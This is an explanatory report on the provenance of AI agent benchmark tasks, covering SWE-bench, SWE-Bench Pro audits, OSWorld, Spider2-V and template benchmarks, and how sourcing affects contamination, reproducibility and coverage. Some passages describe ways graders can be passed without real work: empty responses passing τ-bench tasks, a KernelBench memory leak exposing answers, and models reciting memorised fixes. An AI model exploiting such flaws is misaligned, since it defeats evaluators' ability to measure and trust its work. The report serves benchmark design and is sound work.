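# Where agent benchmark tasks come from, and what that does to contamination, reproducibility and coverage

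## What an agent task is made of and where it can come from

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for measuring how well AI agents do practical work. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a computer desktop, over many steps. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment, and a grader that decides whether the agent carried out the instruction. The environment includes the files, applications, websites and accounts that the agent works with, in their starting state. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a check on the final state of the files, another model, or people. Many tasks also have a reference solution, which is a result that the task's makers know to be correct.

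Older benchmarks for language models are more like exams. A multiple-choice test needs only questions, options and an answer key, and is graded by comparing letters. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why agent tasks are harder to get right: someone has to set up the environment and tools, and the grader has to recognise success in many forms, because the outcome is unstructured (a reply, a changed file, a working program). Grading went wrong in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with customers. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

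The parts of an agent task can also have different authors, writing at different times and for different reasons. Provenance means where each part came from and what people did to it afterwards. It affects whether the tested model has already seen the material, whether another laboratory can run the same test, and how much of the world's software and work the score represents.

### One task taken apart

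Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* (2023) from bug reports and their fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks a year later, which led to a set of 500. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models, until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. One of the 500 tasks, django__django-11099, is small enough to examine in full.

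The bug was in the pattern Django uses to check new usernames, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols such as @ and the full stop. The pattern ended in `$`, which most programmers read as "the end of the text". In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break.

The instruction that the agent receives is an ordinary bug report. Robert Grosse filed it on Django's public bug tracker as ticket 30257, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, so that its maintainers would correct the pattern. Ticket numbers suggest a date around mid-March 2019. Grosse explained the quirk, proposed a replacement pattern, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, and called the change trivial, so the instruction contains nearly the whole answer. To keep later discussion from giving away the solution, SWE-bench includes only the report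 and comments posted before the first version of the fix, but this does not help when the report itself contains the solution.

The environment is Django's code as it stood just before the fix. Django uses the version-control system Git, which gives every saved state of the code (a commit) its own identifier, and the task stores that identifier instead of the code. Many contributors wrote the code over many years to run websites, and it is public on GitHub. The benchmark's makers copied each project's repository on the day they collected the tasks, in case the project later rewrote or deleted part of its history. They also worked out by hand which Python version, supporting packages and installation command each release needed to run.

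The reference solution, called the gold patch in code-repair tasks, changes two lines, one in the validator for plain English letters and one in the validator for letters of any script. In both, it replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. The ticket lists Ryan Schave, who presumably wrote the patch, as its owner. In the comments, a reviewer noted that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The reply was that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, so the patch kept the original `^` and adopted only the second half of Grosse's suggestion. Graham (2019), in *Fellow Reports*, lists the proposed change, pull request 11099, among those reviewed or committed in the week ending 23 March 2019. The corrected lines are now easy to find, for instance on Django's documentation site.

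The tests came from the same pull request. SWE-bench's software turns a pull request's changes to files with "test" in their path into the grader, and the rest into the gold patch. Here the tests check that the validators reject every name in two lists, each of which includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The old validators accept that name, so the tests fail until the code is repaired. Django's developers keep such tests so that they will notice if an old bug returns. These tests, too, have been copied well beyond Django's own repository, and anyone can read them in *test_validators.py* in the copy of Django that the Debian operating system distributes.

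During a run, the agent gets the report and the code but never sees the tests. After it edits the files, the benchmark's software runs the tests that failed before and should now pass, along with others that passed before and should still pass. The agent solves the task only if all of them pass.

The people who wrote the report, patch and tests for django__django-11099 were not writing them for a benchmark. The benchmark work came years later and was mostly selection. OpenAI had three developers rate each task for vague instructions and unfair tests, and dropped any task in which at least one of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks they screened. django__django-11099 passed, so this filter is part of its provenance.

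### The four sources

A record of a finished repair is a convenient source of tasks because it already supplies the instruction, the starting state, the answer and the grader. Other sources supply fewer of these parts.

| Source | What the makers start from | Why the material exists | Public beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of finished work | Bug reports with their fixes, published papers with their code, past competitions | Someone needed the work done, or set it as a contest | Usually |
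| Documentation and tutorials | Manuals, how-to guides, worked lessons | To teach people what a program can do | Usually |
| Expert authoring | A specialist's knowledge of a job | The specialist writes the task for the test | Usually not |
| Live user data | Requests that people made of a working product | The user wanted help | Usually not |

A tutorial gives a procedure and often a finished example, but someone still has to turn it into a goal with starting files and a way to check the result. An expert writing a task from scratch has to produce everything. A user's request is a real instruction, but it often has no known correct answer, in which case the benchmark's makers need another standard for judging the agent's work.

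Most benchmarks mix these sources. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of records of finished work that experts then judged. Language models now also draft many tasks by rewriting a guide as an instruction, inventing the starting files or writing the tests, and people check the drafts with varying care. This drafting adds a step to a task's provenance but doesn't remove the earlier ones, so if a model wrote the task from a public tutorial, the tested model may well have been trained on that tutorial.

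### Contamination, reproducibility and coverage

Contamination occurs when the tested model gets task material it was not meant to have. There are three kinds, which have different remedies.

Training contamination means that the task, or the public source it was made from, was in the model's training data. A model trained on a 2024 copy of GitHub probably had the corrected username pattern in its training data, because the pattern had been in Django's code for five years by then. The relevant date is the model's training cutoff, because its training data contains nothing later.

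Search-time contamination happens during the test, when the agent searches the web and finds the question's source or its answer. If an agent working on the same bug has a browser, it could open Django's documentation site and copy the two corrected lines, whatever its training cutoff.

In an environment leak, the answer is in the environment that the agent was given. Zhu and colleagues retell an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write code for graphics processors. The benchmark's software did not clear the correct results from the processor's memory, so a submitted program could fetch them by reading past the end of its own data. Cutting off web access would not have prevented this leak, and it would not prevent training contamination either. A reader therefore learns little from the claim that a benchmark is "contaminated" without knowing the route.

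A benchmark is reproducible if others can run the same tasks from the same starting state and get comparable scores. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark makers to freeze the environment at release and not to rely on outside websites that keep changing. Even frozen code can be hard to run on other machines. The *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, reports scores on the 484 of 500 tasks that the group validated on its own machines. The missing 16 tasks are 3.2% of the set, which hardly matters when two models' scores are far apart but can matter when they differ by a point or two.

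There are two kinds of coverage. Feature coverage is the share of a program's functions that the tasks exercise. A set of spreadsheet tasks that only involves sorting and summing has low feature coverage, even if the tasks are hard. Work coverage is the share of occupations or work activities that the tasks represent. The source of the tasks limits both. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with 100 of the most downloaded Python packages and ended with 12 projects, and Django alone accounts for 37% of the tasks. A high score on SWE-bench is good evidence that an agent can repair popular, well-tested Python code, but much weaker evidence about other programming, and weaker still about other work.

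### Exposure of the source and exposure of the benchmark

Training contamination has two routes, which discussions of prevention often conflate. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a training corpus drawn from the web archive Common Crawl, distinguishes datasets whose makers built them from text already on the web from datasets that someone uploaded after their creation. In the first case, called source exposure here, the material can enter training data before the benchmark exists. In the second, called benchmark exposure, the packaged tasks enter it later.

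The Django task has both. Grosse's report and the fix were public in March 2019, and SWE-bench appeared in October 2023. For the four and a half years in between, any developer who gathered code from the web could collect the question, the answer and the tests, and there was no benchmark yet to tell them what to exclude. When OpenAI released the verified set, it warned that because the tasks come from public GitHub repositories, large models trained on internet text have probably seen them.

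Since 2023 the packaged task has been public too. SWE-bench's website shows how to download every part, including the gold patch, in a few lines of code, with a request not to look at the patch when trying to solve the problem. Other people have republished the tasks. One dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, reproduces the report for django__django-11099 together with its starting commit, the file that needs the repair and the line numbers to change. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says this usually happens to new benchmarks, with copies spreading so quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets that developers struggle to keep them all out of the next training corpus.

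A model's behaviour often can't show which route the material took. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows a Google model reciting this fix from the task's identifier. The fix could have reached the model by either route, because the identifier is just the project's name and the pull request number.

The usual protections apply to the package. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends that makers encrypt their test data, for example in a password-protected archive with the password published alongside it, and that hosting sites leave the data out of their online viewers. A web crawler will not open the archive, but a researcher can. Makers can also put a canary string in the files, a unique marker that lets developers find the benchmark and filter it out of their training data. The strictest measure is a private set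 of tasks, which the makers do not publish.

All of these can prevent benchmark exposure, but none of them affects source exposure. Even if SWE-bench had never released any files, the username fix would still be in Django's repository, on its documentation site and in Debian's archive, with no canary string in any of them. SWE-bench's multimodal version, whose tasks include screenshots, leaves the gold patch and the tests blank in its test portion, but a task's identifier still gives the project and the pull request the fix came from.

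Addressing source exposure requires different material. One option is to use newer material. Jimenez and colleagues proposed to keep collecting new issues and to test each model only on issues created after its training date. A model with a later cutoff then needs newer issues. The other option is to use material that was never public. OpenAI gives its own benchmark GDPval as an example, in which experts in each field write the tasks privately. Keeping the package private then prevents most of the exposure, provided that the expert did not adapt the task from something already on the web.

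## The case for taking tasks from public code, papers and competitions

Many of the best-known agent benchmarks take their tasks from public records, even though those records expose the answers before the benchmark exists. The main reason is that the tasks are real work that somebody wanted done and somebody else accepted. Jimenez and colleagues contrast this with older programming tests, whose self-contained problems take a few lines to solve. Public code also provides software on a scale that no benchmark maker could afford to write for a test. The average SWE-bench task puts the agent in a codebase of 438,000 lines and about 3,000 files, and the original fix touches about 33 lines.

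Public sources also supply many tasks that take little human labor to collect. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and ended with 21,336 usable tasks from 3,468 projects, with software and language models doing nearly all the work.

The source material comes with its own tests. The median SWE-bench task runs 51 tests of older behaviour in addition to the tests for the bug itself. Anyone who doubts a grade can also read the original discussion and run the fix to check it. Critics learned much of what they know about these benchmarks' faults because this material is public.

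### From merged change to task

Later coding benchmarks have reused much of the SWE-bench method. Jimenez and colleagues began with the 93,139 pull requests of 12 projects. They kept a request only if the maintainers had merged it (accepted it into the project's code), it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's tests. To find the issue, their software searched the request's title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". These three conditions left 11,407 candidates.

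Each candidate task uses the project's code from the commit just before the change. For the rest of the environment, Jimenez and colleagues used one setup for each release of each project. A separate setup for every task would have been more reliable but too much work, and a single setup per project would often have failed on older code.

Next they ran the pull request's tests twice, once before applying the fix and once after. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. A test that passes both times can't detect the bug, and one that fails both times would reject the correct fix.

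They also threw out candidates whose first run produced the kind of error Python reports when a test calls a function that does not exist. Such a test probably uses a name invented for the fix, which an agent that has read only the issue can't be expected to guess.

After filtering, 2,294 tasks remained, about one pull request in forty. Software selected the tasks, apart from the setup work. Nobody compared each issue with its tests to see whether the issue described what the tests checked.

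### Papers and competitions

The same approach works wherever finished work has left a result that someone can check. CORE-Bench uses published papers that come with code and data. The agent has to get a paper's code running and then answer questions about the output, for example by giving a value from one of the resulting tables. ScienceAgentBench takes individual data-analysis steps from published papers, and the agent has to write a program that carries them out. MLE-bench uses past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets the data and the competition's description and submits predictions, and its score can be compared with those of the original competitors.

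Competitions have an advantage over bug reports because they come with a scoring rule that had to be fair to all entrants. Papers are a more limited source, because a benchmark maker can only use what the researchers released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 AI systems for doing research and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The sample is small and comes from one field, so it is only a rough guide to how many papers could become tasks.

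### Tests written for collaborators

Developers write issues and pull requests for their colleagues. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* argued in July 2026 that these records often grow out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and that the description, code and tests do not always fit together as a self-contained task. A developer usually writes the tests alongside the fix, to confirm that the change works, and the tests can refer to details of the fix that the issue never mentions. This does no harm in the project, where reviewers see the fix and the tests together and can ask questions, but an agent sees only the issue and the old code.

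OpenAI tried to measure the problem in two audits. In the first, published in February 2026, it examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its own model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model.

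The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, the issue in pylint-dev__pylint-4551 asks for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to show the types programmers have declared for their variables. The developer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. An agent could make the tool draw correct diagrams and still fail, because the tests stop with an import error before they check anything. Jimenez and colleagues designed their filter for import errors to remove this kind of task. It's unclear why this one got through, and OpenAI's 2024 screening also missed it.

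Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behavior the instruction did not specify. One example is sympy__sympy-18199, a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. It is based on a pull request that addressed three separate issues in a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where only the remainder after division by p matters. The instruction describes only one of them, that the function misses the solution x = 0, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

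These percentages cover only the hard tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not check may have faults too, especially ones that let wrong answers pass, because it checked only tasks that a strong model kept failing. Even so, an agent that solved everything except the 82 flawed tasks would score 83.6%, which left very little room for genuine improvement on the best score at the time, 80.9%. Narrow tests also increase the advantage from training contamination, since a model trained on the Pylint fix may produce the name `get_annotation`, which it would not get from understanding the problem alone.

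### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, in which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI introduced this benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. They pointed out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, and they left out such small edits. Their average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. They also capped each project at 100 tasks so that none could dominate the way Django does in SWE-bench.

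The larger change was to the instructions. Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together showed a problem being solved, so they did not need a ready-made issue. People then wrote each instruction from project records such as commit messages and discussions. Each instruction has a problem statement written like an issue, a list of requirements and, if the solution needs new functions or classes, an interface section that names them. The requirements follow the tests closely, so if a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message. One task asks the agent to add Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library, a public catalogue of books, and its requirements name the new function, `stage_from_google_books`, which is the kind of detail that would have fixed the Pylint task.

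Professional engineers built the environments. Deng and colleagues then ran the tests several times on the correct solution to catch any that passed only sometimes, and had people remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full instructions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But the requirements may also make the work itself easier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some of the requirements for the Open Library task, for example, specify which file to change and what to put there, details a programmer would normally have to work out.

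OpenAI reports that scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches a GPT-5 run in which Deng and colleagues capped spending at $2 per task. The top score in their main results was already 43.6%, and one version of GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the cap and 41.8% in the main results. So part of the rise probably reflects a bigger budget rather than better models, though going from 43.6% to 80.3% would still be fast.

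OpenAI then audited the public set. An automatic filter compared each task's instruction and tests with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways:

- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, ran the tests and explored each project's code, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
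- Five experienced engineers judged each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. It found overly strict tests, instructions that omitted something the tests checked, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another Open Library task, whose instruction calls for one space while the hidden test checks for two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. The engineers and agents reviewing the tasks differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

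The share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because the 445 tasks that the filter passed did not get the deeper review. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it sells models and can blame their failures on flawed tests. But people at Scale AI, which created the benchmark, found at least as much to fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went through all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs dealt with the grading software or the environment, for instance by running only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite, so the two thirds of tasks that were repaired or discarded were not all impossible. But in 141 tasks the tests depended on something the instruction did not state.

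In one of those tasks, taken from the security scanner Vuls, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the correct program falls back on the name of its folder, and the test checks for "Sample". Agents that followed the instruction returned "Sample.app", because the instruction didn't mention removing ".app". No system had solved this task before the repair. Once the instruction mentioned the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

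Other instructions gave too much detail. Dan and colleagues classified 22 tasks as having instructions that gave away the solution or the tests, some of them by going through the correct change file by file. Anyone who rewrites real issues for a benchmark has to include enough detail for correct solutions to pass without giving the agent a solution to copy.

They required a repaired instruction to state every behaviour that the tests check, but not how the original developer achieved it. They did not change tests to fit an instruction, and usually discarded a task if its tests were faulty. After each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new instruction. They kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a stronger check than testing whether a model can pass, because a model might have memorised the original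 fix.

The cleaned set has 642 tasks, and the best system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of them. Cleaning it took 23 engineers 404 hours in total, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the initial checks had flagged. So engineers can turn records of collaboration into fair tests with a reasonable amount of work. But by the time this set was clean, the strongest systems could solve almost all of it. OpenAI responded to the same faults by calling instead for experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch.

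### Collecting newer tasks

Such repairs do not reduce training contamination. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested. One defence, which Jimenez and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to test each model only on issues newer than its training cutoff.

The obstacle to adding new tasks every month is preparing their environments. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a benchmark covering several programming languages, for which 68 experts took about a year to produce 1,632 tasks. A benchmark that needs new tasks every month can't be built that way, so both of the main projects of this kind use language models to set up the environments.

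In SWE-rebench, a language model reads the files that explain how to install a project and writes a list of installation steps. If the installation or the tests fail, the model reads the error messages and tries again. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Badertdinov and colleagues chose 294 of the remaining tasks, from 169 projects, as a benchmark. They run every model themselves, five times each, with the same prompts and tools. Their public table marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release, which is cautious because a model's training data ends some time before its release.

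SWE-bench-Live, which Zhang and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses an agent for the setup. The agent installs packages and runs the project's tests inside a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system, until the tests pass. Old code often fails with the latest versions of the packages it depends on, so the system offers the agent only versions that existed on the date of the task's starting commit. Zhang and colleagues then run each task's tests several times and drop the task if the results vary. Their first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025, and they planned to add more every month.

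New tasks arrive slowly. SWE-bench-Live's first release averages a little over 80 tasks per month, so a model whose training data ended three months before the test would have about 250 new tasks to attempt. If it solved half of them, its score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points. The tasks also don't stay new, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include everything in that first release.

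A changing set of tasks makes scores harder to compare. The same model, Meta's Llama 3.3, solved 8.2% of SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2025 and 11.2% of those from March and April. A fair comparison between this month's model and last year's requires running both on the same tasks, and those tasks must be new to both.

The greater weakness is quality, because automation removes the people who might have noticed a narrow test. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to replace them with a language model trained on the ratings from OpenAI's 2024 screening. It agreed with the human ratings of whether a task's tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It agreed on whether the issue was clear 79% of the time, which is no better than always giving the more common answer. The ratings it learned from were also imperfect, since the Pylint and SymPy tasks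 had passed the same screening. Badertdinov and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone and that this can lower scores. A low score on new tasks could therefore mean that the tested model can no longer rely on memory, or that more of the tasks are broken.

### Restrictive licences and private code

Deng and colleagues relied on licensing and secrecy rather than dates to limit contamination. For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, they used only projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use the code but generally require those who distribute software containing it to release that software under the same terms. They reasoned that companies with proprietary models would rather leave such code out of their training data than risk a legal dispute.

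SWE-Bench Pro also includes 858 tasks from other copyleft projects, which are kept private to check later whether models have become unusually good at the public ones. The last 276 tasks come from code bought from start-up companies. SWE-Bench Pro publishes scores for these tasks but not the tasks themselves.

The argument from licences assumes that developers leave copyleft code out of their training data, but Deng and colleagues give no direct evidence that they do. The code is as easy to download as any other. OpenAI's probes found some memorised material from SWE-Bench Pro, though no model reproduced a complete fix. That is a better result than for SWE-bench Verified, but the licences may not be the reason, because a fix of 107 lines is much harder to reproduce from memory than a fix of two, even if both were in the training data.

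The licence rule is also hard to combine with collecting new tasks. SWE-rebench accepts only projects with permissive licences, which let others reuse code with few conditions. Deng and colleagues consider these projects the most likely to be in training data already.

Code that was never public gives much better protection against source exposure, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. OpenAI's audit and the later repairs both covered only the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The other 1,134 came from the same process, so many of them probably have the same faults, and only the people who hold them can check. Testing a company's model on a private task also means sending the task to that company. Deng and colleagues used only the public set for their detailed analysis, to avoid leaking the start-ups' code.

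### Canary strings and gated release

A canary string is easy to add to a benchmark, but it only works if model developers filter out text that contains it. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, it does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

Most of the evidence on whether developers honour these markers comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022. Its creators intended every task file, and any discussion of the benchmark, to include the same long string of random characters. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that produces it has almost certainly seen it in training. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 both reproduced it. GPT-4's base version also recalled large parts of the code for four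 of the 19 benchmark tasks tested.

Later models can also produce the string. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among them. According to the post, Google has confirmed that it removes text matching known benchmark questions rather than filtering by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also catches questions copied without the string. The post's author considers it weaker, but both think developers should ideally use both methods. Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that it does filter by canary string, and the post's author can't explain how the string reached Claude Opus 4.5.

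A model that can reproduce the string was not necessarily trained on the tasks, because the string may have come from a web page about BIG-bench. The four recalled tasks are more direct evidence, but only for one old model. Still, the evidence shows that several leading developers have let text containing the string into their training data, by choice in Google's case, so benchmark makers should not count on the string to keep their tasks out.

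Gated release, such as a password-protected archive, does not need the same cooperation. OpenAI recommends password protection along with strict filtering for canary strings, but reports no test of how well either works. The protection lasts only until someone posts the archive's contents publicly, which is more likely when a benchmark has many users.

Neither method affects source exposure, so for tasks from public code they can protect only what the benchmark's makers added, such as the choice of tasks and any instructions they wrote. The original SWE-bench added very little. The additions in SWE-Bench Pro include the requirements and interfaces, and GPT-5 lost two thirds of its score without them.

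## The case for building tasks from documentation and tutorials

Pull requests record changes to code, but most computer work leaves no such record. When an office worker removes duplicate names from a spreadsheet, nobody publishes the request, the original file and the accepted result. Benchmark makers who want to test agents on ordinary desktop programs have therefore turned to the texts and videos that teach people to use those programs.

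A manual goes through a program's functions one by one, so benchmark makers can spread tasks over its sections and see which functions they have left out. Manuals can be very thorough. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the official guide to Calc, LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, into 536 sections and the documentation of the image editor GIMP into 1,870. A tutorial covers less of the program, but it supplies more of what a task needs: a goal that somebody presumably wants to reach, an end state that software can check, and often a file to start from.

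Instructional material also reduces the need for experts. A computer scientist who has never used a particular data tool can work through its official tutorial and then write a task about it.

### Questions, guides and videos in OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, and eight applications, including the Chrome browser, the email program Thunderbird, GIMP and three LibreOffice programs. Xie and colleagues looked for examples in official help pages, forums such as Reddit and Super User, how-to sites such as WikiHow, and videos on YouTube and TikTok, and used views and votes to judge which were popular and helpful. For each task, they then wrote the instruction, found or recreated the files, and wrote a program to check the result. In one instruction, which keeps the tone of a forum post, the user has closed the slide panel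 in Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program, and doesn't know how to get it back. The work took about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task.

Xie and colleagues list the websites they used for each application but not how many tasks came from each kind of source. Their other counts imply that at most 186 tasks, about half the benchmark, could have come directly from a guide, a video or a forum question. Of the rest, 84 came from earlier benchmarks, including 30 of the 47 Impress tasks, and 101 involve several applications, with two tasks in both groups. They could not find enough examples of multi-application tasks online, so they brainstormed, sometimes combining existing examples.

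Forums also supplied tasks that no manual would contain. Thirty OSWorld tasks are impossible because users had asked about features that had been removed or never existed. An agent passes such a task by declaring it impossible.

### Turning one tutorial into a task

*Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024) relied more heavily on official tutorials. The benchmark has 494 tasks in 20 professional data tools. Its ten annotators collected 217 source pages, and it also reuses material from two earlier benchmarks. The paper describes in detail the conversion of a tutorial on running dbt, which transforms data in a warehouse, from Airflow, which runs data jobs on a schedule. A package called Cosmos connects the two.

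The annotator worked through the tutorial on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and summarised it in five steps. The full procedure was too long for one task, so the annotator used only the last two.

The annotator then wrote two versions of the instruction, an abstract one that gives the goal without the steps and a verbose one that explains each step. Cao and colleagues required at least two changes to every tutorial, to make the task more realistic and to limit contamination. For this task, the annotator replaced the tutorial's example project with another, jaffle-shop, and added a requirement that the job run every day at 10:00 a.m.

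The annotator wrote a setup script that copies an unfinished Airflow project onto the virtual machine, starts Airflow's web server, opens the applications and logs in. The agent therefore starts partway through a project, which is often where users are when they ask for help.

The grader runs the finished job, confirms that Airflow reports success, and then compares the job's parts and schedule with the known correct result. It does not check which buttons the agent clicked, so an agent can pass without following the tutorial's steps.

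Two other annotators then tested the task. They followed the detailed steps to see whether a correct solution passed, varied unimportant steps, and made deliberate mistakes to see whether the grader caught them. The average task took about four hours, including these checks.

The two changes prevent an agent from passing by repeating the tutorial exactly, but most of the procedure is the same. The replacement project also gives weak protection, because jaffle-shop is the dbt developers' public demonstration project, and a model trained on the web has probably seen it many times.

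### Starting from a program's functions

Other benchmark makers began with what a program can do and used documentation as one aid among several. In *MCPWorld*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 201 tasks for ten open-source applications, including the 3D graphics program Blender and the flashcard program Anki. They aimed to cover each application's fundamental functions, combining their own choices with suggestions from language models, technical documentation, blogs and forums. Two other designers checked each task against its source material. No application has more than 25 tasks, however, so the benchmark can cover only a small selection of the functions in a large program such as Blender, which has 23 tasks for 4.8 million lines of code.

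For *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used documentation, tutorials and community questions to find realistic goals, but people with experience of each program designed the tasks. The first release has 300 tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. In 180 of them, the agent uses at least one of 18 applications that Shen and colleagues built, such as an online bank and a shop. These imitate familiar services but were new, so no existing tutorial could give the exact steps. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report how many tasks came from each source.

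*WorkArena* (2024) focuses on one product, ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests and other internal services. Its 33 tasks are divided much as a manual would be and cover the product's core functions, such as filtering lists, filling in forms, ordering from a catalogue and searching a knowledge base.

### Templates

WorkArena turns its 33 tasks into 19,912 instances by using templates, which are tasks with blanks in them. In a task about adding a contact to a phone, the blanks might be the name and the number. At the start of each run, software picks values for the blanks and uses them to fill in the instruction, prepare the starting state and set what the grader checks for.

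*AndroidWorld* (2024) applies this method to phones. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests a new phone agent on the benchmark, describes 116 hand-written tasks in 20 applications, with millions of possible variations. A number called a random seed determines the values that vary within a task, so two laboratories using the same seed get the same instances. AndroidWorld also installs fixed versions of its open-source applications and resets the phone's clock to the same minute in October 2023 before every task.

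Templates make a memorised answer, such as a phone number, useless by changing the values in each instance, but the route through the menus stays the same. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld varies names, numbers and dates but does not systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the applications. Templates therefore give little protection against a memorised procedure, which is what a tutorial teaches.

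They also make a benchmark look larger than it is. According to *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), a paper on training agents for this kind of office software, a single WorkArena task about searching the knowledge base accounts for 1,000 instances, and two tasks about menus account for another 1,600. An agent that can do one of those searches can probably do most of the others, so the 1,000 instances reveal far less about its abilities than 1,000 different tasks would. A margin of error that treats all 19,912 WorkArena instances as independent would therefore be much too small.

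Random values can also cause faults. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that AndroidWorld's setup code makes impossible combinations of values less likely, but no automatic check confirms in advance that every combination works. *MAPLE* reports that badly chosen values can make a task fail, and that rigid graders sometimes reject an agent that reached the goal in a different valid way.

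### Tasks that models write from a manual

Language models can now do much of the conversion from documentation to tasks. Yoon and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one section of a manual at a time, including its pictures, and asked for up to two tasks based on it. Each could have a setup task that creates any data needed and a main task that uses the function in the section. For a section on hiding columns, for example, the model might write a setup task that fills in a small table and a main task that hides one of its columns.

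Several rules in the prompt make the results easier to check. The program always starts with a blank document, the outcome must be visible on the screen, and the task can't leave a choice to the agent, as "choose any color" would. Yoon and colleagues also skipped sections that involve outside files or other applications. These rules exclude a lot of ordinary work, including even saving a file, which changes little on the screen.

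Yoon and colleagues inspected 150 of the generated tasks, 50 for each of three LibreOffice programs. They judged 93.3% to be something a real user might do, but only 84% to be feasible. Most of the infeasible tasks had ambiguous instructions or needed a missing file or object. Calc had the lowest share of feasible tasks, at 80%.

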